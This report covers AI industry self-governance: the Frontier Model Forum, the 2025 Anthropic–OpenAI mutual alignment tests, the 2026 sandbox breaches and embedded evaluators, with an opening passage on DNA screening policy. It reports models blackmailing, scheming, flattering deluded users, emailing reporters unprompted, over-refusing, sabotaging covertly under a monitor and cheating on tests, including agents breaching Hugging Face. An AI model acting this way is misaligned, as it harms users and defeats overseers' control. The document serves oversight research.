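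Others worry about regulatory capture, in which established companies shape a rule to keep newcomers out. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists it among the problems that American policy has to manage. Hovde and colleagues find this concern unconvincing for screening. About four companies control much of the bulk market, but they compete hard, and dozens of smaller firms sell specialised products for which screening is a small part of the cost. Free tools lower that cost further. Two of the three authors work for a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Their argument is stronger on software costs than on labour costs, because a skilled person must still review the orders that free software flags, and a company with thousands of orders a day can spread that salary more easily than a start-up with twenty. They suggest lighter paperwork for small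 firms that already work closely with their customers, which would help if the regulator could distinguish firms that know their customers well from firms that skip checks.

They also cite a British analysis that found £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent on compulsory screening. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that chance, and nobody knows either well.

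On balance, the case for a mandate seems stronger, mainly because the voluntary system has had since 2009 to require checks on its members and has not done so. But a law that only required companies to screen could repeat the protocol's weakness on a larger scale. The law would also need someone to test providers or read their records. Hovde and colleagues want conformity assessments, and Hopkins recommends using NIST's benchmarks and the government's purchasing power.

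Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026, before the letter appeared. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require providers to screen orders and customers, and set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In August, Hopkins still listed congressional gridlock as an obstacle, despite support from both parties.

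The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. IBBIS expected tougher requirements under the federal framework to take effect in October 2026, and hoped that a Californian bill and the European Union's planned Biotech Act would add their own in 2027. It estimated a roughly 15% chance that none of the three would be strict enough to change companies' behaviour. But the federal policy covers only scientists who receive government grants. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that Congress has the text of a wider law available and could extend the duty to all other customers. Until it does, a provider that sells only to privately funded buyers can ignore the federal policy without losing orders.

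## AI developers test each other's models, 2023 to 2025

At the White House in July 2023, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, voluntarily promised to test their systems before release, partly with outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to guard unreleased model weights against theft. They also agreed to create or join a forum for developing common safety standards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Chinese, Korean and French ones, promised to publish safety frameworks stating what level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

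Neither set of promises required a company to show competitors its practices or set a penalty for breaking the promises. Each company would largely judge its own progress, as American chemical companies did in the first years of Responsible Care. Fortune (2026) wrote that, with little regulation in the United States, the world has in effect relied on the industry to regulate itself.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members tell each other

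Within days of the White House event, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's director listed the same six members in testimony to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole, 2026), so Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers were still not members.

In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Forum describes in *FMF Information Sharing*:

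- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give an answer that its developer trained it to refuse;
- threats, meaning people who try to steal or tamper with models, and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or act without human control.

Only member companies receive information shared under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Forum worked with the companies' experts and lawyers for about a year to settle what the companies could share and how to protect them legally. It also tried out briefings on work that members were publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks that Anthropic had found.

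The Forum reports in its *Progress Update* that members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. This is probably useful, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's. But the only evidence outsiders have of these exchanges is the Forum's own report. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter notes in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how members enforce it. The same commenter saw an advantage in privacy, because a company's lawyers might let researchers share a sensitive finding with a rival even if they would never allow its publication.

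The scheme resembles INPO's circulation of lessons between nuclear plants, but INPO also checks on site that members have acted on the most serious lessons. The Forum's members exchange information but do not examine one another's practices. The Forum's three categories do not cover how a member decides on a release or handles an incident, and a member that learned of a new jailbreak could do nothing about it and the others might not find out. The exchange also has legal limits, and in a May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asks for clearer protections so that companies will share more.

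### Two rivals exchange tests

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers or users intend. Both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reported Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) reported its tests of Anthropic's. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested.

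| | Anthropic as tester | OpenAI as tester |
|---|---|---|
| The other company's models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Its own models, for comparison | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Access | Public developer connection, some outside filters relaxed | The same |
| Main method | A Claude-based agent that held long simulated conversations; hand-built scenarios | OpenAI's internal tests; 13 scenarios designed with Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation |
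| Behaviours | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, evading oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting jailbreaks, inventing facts, scheming |

Both companies ran their tests through the API, which software developers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its own models because they would have interrupted the tests. The results therefore describe the models and not products such as ChatGPT, where extra filters and instructions may have prevented some of the behaviour. Both reports describe the tested models as public, although Fortune later wrote that the companies had tested them before release. The tests took place before OpenAI released GPT-5.

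### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

Anthropic did most of its testing with an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 that plays a user and invents the setting. The agent worked from 250 starting instructions. Claude then scored the conversations, which did not identify the model being graded unless that model named itself, and Anthropic's staff read some transcripts. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 of 80 turns. Bowman and colleagues warn that the absolute scores mean little because they depend on which situations the agent tried.

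GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than Anthropic expected. In one milder case, GPT-4.1 helped a simulated financial adviser move a cautious 68-year-old widow's savings into risky products with higher fees. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Claude Sonnet 4 was more cautious still, as was o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. o3's caution also led it to refuse harmless requests in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

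A second agent chose its own lines of attack and examined each model 50 times, for about half an hour each time. OpenAI's models were again somewhat easier to misuse, but o3 no longer did better than the Claude models. The ranking is not firm, because it changed between two tests by the same company.

All the models except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, meaning flattering or agreeing with the user. In the worst cases, a model encouraged someone who appeared to have delusions. It usually disagreed at first and suggested that the person get help, then became encouraging after a few more messages. Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most, but o3 did it too. In one conversation, o3 accepted a simulated cancer patient's increasingly elaborate story that an oncologist was poisoning them.

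Every model also sometimes reported wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, Opus 4 slightly more often than the rest. In one test, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought. When executives tried to send the water back to luxury hotels, the model emailed reporters. The auditing agent had made this easy by drawing the model's attention to a file of press contacts, a step that Bowman and colleagues call "somewhat gratuitous". The test shows that the model could do this, but not how often it would in real use.

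Anthropic also used hand-built scenarios in which a model working for a fictional company had a chance to do harm. o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. These figures are not comparable with those for the other models, because Anthropic had to adapt the scenarios for o3 and o4-mini. Overall, GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models.

In another test, each model had to do an ordinary task and secretly carry out a harmful one while a second model watched for suspicious behavior. The Claude models succeeded at the secret task much more often than OpenAI's models. Anthropic attributed most of the difference to Claude being more capable in a set-up that did not suit OpenAI's models. No model succeeded often enough to cause acute concern.

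### What OpenAI found in Anthropic's models

OpenAI's first group of tests checked whether a model prioritizes its instructions correctly. The company that builds a product on a model usually gives it standing instructions, which a user should not be able to override. In one test, the standing instructions contained a password and simulated users tried to extract it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3, when a user's requests conflicted with the standing instructions.

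The Claude models did less well at resisting jailbreaks. OpenAI asked each model 60 forbidden questions in roughly 20 variations, and o3 and o4-mini scored a little higher than the Claude models. But when OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the failures, they concluded that most of the gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often marked tactful ones as failures, and the Claude models gave more tactful ones. In one case, a landlord asked for help with discrimination, Opus 4 instead explained how to choose tenants lawfully, and the grader marked the response as a failure. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly weaker than all the reasoning models.

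The companies' models differed most in how they handled not knowing an answer. OpenAI asked factual questions with web search turned off, which makes models more likely to invent answers. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions. On a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also invented more. On a second test, of short factual questions, o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so refusing more often had not made Claude's remaining answers much more reliable. With web search on, such questions were almost trivial for current models.

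OpenAI tested for scheming, which includes lying to a supervisor or deliberately doing badly on a test, by running each of 13 scenarios 100 times per model. In one scenario, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then found that breaking the promise would give a much better result. The average rate of scheming was below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates, while Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning switched on than off. Overall, the two companies' models showed almost no difference. Some models wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, which makes good behaviour harder to interpret.

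### How fairly a rival can test

Each company knew its own models much better than the other's, which affected the results. Anthropic had designed its tools for Claude and passed commands to OpenAI's models as plain text instead of using the mechanism OpenAI provides. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all transcripts. Anthropic also had no way to preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt o3 and o4-mini most. It left out o3-pro because Anthropic's tools did not work with that model.

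OpenAI had a similar problem in a test where the models had to act as mathematics tutors without giving away the answer. Its own models accept an extra layer of developer instructions that Claude does not have. OpenAI left this layer out to compare the companies more directly, so it tested its own models without a safeguard that customers could use. With the layer, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1, and GPT-4.1 rose above 0.75.

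A tester's unfamiliarity with another company's model mostly hurts that model's results, but a test designed around weaknesses in the tester's own models can help them. OpenAI had found many of its prompts by looking for weak points in its own models, so it expected Claude to do well on them. Anthropic had likewise designed its blackmail scenarios around Claude's known faults, and they may have missed faults specific to GPT models. These two effects bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody measured how large either was. Both companies declined to treat the results as a precise comparison.

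Another worry is that a company will judge a competitor unfairly, or too kindly because it expects the same in return. Neither report seems to hide the other company's faults or its strengths. Anthropic published detailed examples of OpenAI's models helping with harmful plans, but wrote that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. OpenAI admitted that its reasoning models invented more facts than Claude did. Its report also mentions GPT-5's improvements several times, which softens the criticism of the older models and advertises the new one.

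The companies showed each other their results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Each could therefore ask for changes, and there was no independent observer, as there had been at the German military laboratory in Munich. But the published reports include excerpts from the tests, so readers can judge some of the findings for themselves, which they could not do with the Benelux governments' mutual review.

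### What the companies learned, and what they did not examine

Both companies said the exercise was useful. Anthropic learned about limitations in its models and ways to improve its tests. OpenAI valued Anthropic's unusual test scenarios, such as those involving whistleblowing and the spiritual language that some models drift into during very long conversations. This supports one argument for peer review, that reviewers from a similar organisation have thought about the same problems differently. But OpenAI also wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own existing research priorities, so the tests may have mostly confirmed problems that OpenAI already knew about.

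The effects of the exercise are unclear, because neither company linked a particular fix to the other's tests and both were already working on misuse and sycophancy. Anthropic reported that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, was significantly better at resisting misuse and moderately better on sycophancy. OpenAI reported improvements in both areas with GPT-5, which it had launched in early August, before the reports came out.

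The companies tested each other's models, but the exercise was very limited as a review of the companies themselves. Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 would help with harmful requests. A peer reviewer of OpenAI's procedures would then have asked whether OpenAI knew this before release, who accepted the risk, and how well the filters in its products made up for it. Anthropic did not have the access needed to answer these questions. Neither company examined who could copy the other's model weights, whether the other's safety staff could delay a launch, or what the other had done after its last serious incident.

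The narrow scope probably helped the companies to agree. They were testing products that any customer could already use, so neither had to reveal a future model or let a competitor interview its staff. The testers also wrote their own tests and could send whatever they liked through the API. A company's internal procedures have nothing like a public API, so a reviewer would depend on what the company agreed to show, as the BWC's visitors did.

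Even this limited exchange took a lot of work. Anthropic expected closely coordinated tests to remain a small part of its safety evaluations, partly because of the logistics and partly because such tests often need people who know the other company's models well. It preferred to publish its testing tools so that anyone could use them. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run but thought more standardised tools would make future rounds easier.

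Shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's API access, claiming that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that the co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped to make such tests more regular.

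### The second exchange that has not happened

OpenAI and Anthropic are not known to have carried out a second exchange by December 2026, and no other developer is known to have joined them. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had discussed another exchange under a legally binding agreement. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that the talks took place earlier in the year and that the agreement would not have covered unreleased models.

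Accounts of what happened next conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* described the negotiations as still under way. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) repeated a podcast's account that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Nobody has announced a signed agreement, but the collapse is less certain because Ehsan was writing for investors and had the story second hand.

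Ehsan suggests several reasons why a company's lawyers might object. A rival that tests a model learns its weaknesses and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. Neither danger seems decisive for models already on sale, because a competitor can buy access to them anyway. However, permission to run many tests with some filters off would make it easier to find weaknesses and to distill the model.

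The objection about liability is stronger. If a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, the warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who had suggested a similar idea for mutual testing, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". This liability gives companies a reason to avoid receiving warnings unless every company has to accept them, but it would also make a warning hard to ignore. Ehsan's last concern is that two dominant companies could certify each other, making it harder for smaller companies to compete while doing little to improve safety.

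Competition law is a further obstacle. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Testing a rival's public model is very different from agreeing when to release one, but a cautious lawyer may not want the two companies' staff in regular contact. In a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September 2026, six companies said they would meet regularly to set safety standards. The newsletter suggests that the accord might protect such cooperation, though no court has ruled on this.

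Some cooperation has continued, though it does not amount to a second round of tests. An OpenAI executive said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

Companies can also test public models without anyone's agreement. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations on its own models and those of five other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Independent testers can do the same without a competitor's conflict of interest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports on 25 scenarios in which Gray Swan, a start-up, measured how often models cheat to get a high score without doing the task. The rate ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8%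 for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rivals add less by testing public models when outsiders can produce comparisons like these. Outsiders would still need a company's permission to see its unreleased models, its incident records or how it decides on a release.

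## AI companies open their internal procedures to outsiders, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Anthropic began showing some of its unpublished safety work to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models. By the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies. The assessors come from research groups, a start-up and a consulting firm, and none represents a rival frontier developer.

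### METR checks Anthropic's arguments

METR published its first review of this kind in October 2025. It examined Anthropic's report on sabotage, the risk that a model will deliberately work against the people using it. Anthropic gave METR drafts of the report, both in full and with the cuts planned for the public version. METR (2025) also obtained unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation. Both sides revised their texts several times as a result, and METR eventually agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk.

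In this kind of review, the company makes the case and the reviewer looks for flaws in it. This is quicker than building a separate case from raw evidence, but a reviewer who starts from the company's argument may miss a danger the company never considered.

In February 2026 Anthropic added outside review of its risk reports to its safety framework. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a section on how reviewers are chosen, when they work, what they can access and what their reviews contain. The same version weakened an earlier promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

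GovAI, a British research centre, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the risk reports make Anthropic more transparent but still rely largely on what the company reports about itself. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it won't keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

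In April, Anthropic gave more power over reviews to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors. The trust can now request an outside review of a risk report, and it can approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. This makes it harder for executives to pick a lenient reviewer, although they still propose the names. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps the section on outside review.

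METR (2026) next reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text. It reviewed the 11 February version and then a 3 March revision. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, found that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly but could have improved some parts with more analysis.

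The review that followed in May was much tougher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. The survey was small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

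METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A pass-or-fail review would have left out either the agreement or the criticism. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report it first received and one that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make, which let readers see what the company had got wrong the first time.

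Later that month METR published *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered several companies. Earlier contracts had required METR to get a company's approval for certain evaluation reports, but this time the companies had no right to approve the text. The report calls this a meaningful improvement but warns that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR wanted the whole industry to adopt regular outside assessments of the risks from companies' internal use of AI.

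### The breaches of summer 2026

Up to this point, METR had mostly judged documents and arguments. In July, OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI and Fortune date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out.

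OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published accounts of the incident on 26 August. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI did not keep the agents apart and took a week to recognise the attack as its own, so at least two procedures seem to have failed. A test of the model's hacking skill would not have revealed either weakness.

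Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models got into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. The models should not have been able to reach the open internet. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in "Improving our alignment and security efforts", that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches during outside evaluations, both involving the same contractor, Irregular.

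It is unclear whether the companies would have found the common weakness sooner if they had talked to each other. They could already share information under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, but it does not clearly cover a company's own badly sealed test environment. A company also can't warn others about a breach it has not noticed. If Anthropic had known in April what it disclosed in July, a short notice to the other developers might have led OpenAI to check its own tests, though nobody has shown that it would have.

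A visit could have helped even before anyone noticed a breach, because an engineer from another company could have asked to try opening an outside website from a terminal inside the test environment. The shared contractor also resembles the suppliers that drug companies audit together through Rx-360. Meta and Google could have split the cost of one thorough audit of Irregular's test set-up and both received the report. The audit might still have missed the fault, but neither company would have had to reveal anything about its models to the other.

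METR had published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders could investigate incidents like these. Investigators would read the agents' transcripts, interview employees and look at the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, Tom's Guide reported. METR later investigated Anthropic's incidents as well.

The breaches also led California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to sue OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". He also blamed a company culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. These are allegations, but if the case goes to trial, OpenAI may have to produce internal records that it can withhold from a voluntary reviewer.

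### Two chief executives promise embedded evaluators

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly and committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access inside the company. They would be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment. He spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

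Amodei also wanted evaluators to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted anonymously in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. One of them thought Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

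Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose any major redactions.

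The companies were afraid that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the negotiators had discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is reasonable, since METR has reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they did not reach any sensitive information. But constant supervision could make employees less willing to talk, and a ban on working at two companies at once would make it harder for evaluators to compare them.

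### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. The company said it wanted to be accountable for its decisions but could not publish all the relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It would instead show the information to evaluators, who would publish their reasoning and conclusions.

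Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

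Most other evaluators will get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. SecureBio therefore has a chance to show that it merits both, but also a reason to avoid displeasing Anthropic during the review.

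The terms for METR cover far more of a company's procedures than the model tests OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged in 2025. METR can examine how Anthropic handled an incident as well as how a model behaved.

### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

On 5 November METR published two reports on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from their programme, but it is the best indication so far of what deep access can produce. METR's researchers studied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees.

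Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, METR found that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls on the company's Slack, so it deserves the same suspicion that METR had shown in May towards Anthropic's survey.

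METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared these findings with what the company had told the public in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. In May, METR had criticised Anthropic for overlooking this kind of partial speed-up, which METR could measure six months later because it had the internal data.

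METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

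Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that fully explaining the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and further steps on safety and security.

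His argument about the roadmap is good, although it also suited Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. Because METR had the right to disclose redactions, readers know that the evidence exists and that the company chose to hide it. Otherwise they would have seen a shorter report and assumed that METR had little evidence. INPO's evaluation reports are more secret, but the nuclear regulator and an insurer can read them in full.

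### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They mainly assess whether models behave as intended and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch models that do not.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to work on site for six weeks from early December. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests, many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publicly report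 what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to that of an employee.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI has not released. The second restriction is serious because the summer's breaches showed that a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear Transluce's complaints about access. INPO's president took a similar step at Peach Bottom when he wrote to the directors. Reporting to the committee could matter a good deal if its members are willing to overrule management. Transluce's published terms do not oblige OpenAI to fix any problems Transluce finds.

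Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger pilot, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and to test the systems that monitor models. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

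| Assessor and host | What the assessor may see | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see | The public, with redactions that METR can challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic; the public if Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | The public, in two reports with redactions |
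| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and transcripts, safety documents | A board committee in full; the public in part |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly OpenAI's researchers; the public in part |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he argued that the pilots do not meet Altman's commitment of 12 September, and noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the White House accord instead of that commitment. According to Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors' scopes were narrow and that none of them could read the company's Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment had no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen these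 relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

OpenAI seems to have delivered less so far than Altman promised. The assessors in the pilots may still find important problems with its models, but they are much less likely to find out whether a manager ignored a warning before a launch, because they are mostly looking at models, tests and monitoring systems.

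### What employees may tell the assessors

OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's assessors may talk to freely. The assessors can ask for more people, but if anyone else approaches them, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee who hasn't been approved therefore can't tell them about a problem without the company knowing that he wants to talk. The drug industry's PSCI audits handle this better, because the auditors choose which workers to interview and talk to them in private.

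Apollo also needs a formal statement from OpenAI, or independent proof, before it can publish anything based on these conversations. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits the conclusions, according to an Apollo statement quoted by Mowshowitz. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest misunderstandings, but the best evidence about a company's culture, which people often mention in passing, may never reach the public.

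OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working closely with outside assessors.

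Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, but a cautious employee who reads about them may well decide to say nothing, even if the rules allow staff to speak. On 14 October METR proposed that companies permit private interviews with staff, and the dismissals make that more important.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for this work, although companies give it free access to models. Donors have committed about $71 million to METR in six months. Transluce is not taking money from OpenAI for its pilot either. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that loses a company's goodwill may still lose its access, and with it much of its research. Both companies also choose who reviews them.

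Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a large consulting firm. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leads the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Tom's Guide discusses these ties alongside an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice for judging whether Anthropic should delay a profitable product, though it may do competent work on narrower questions.

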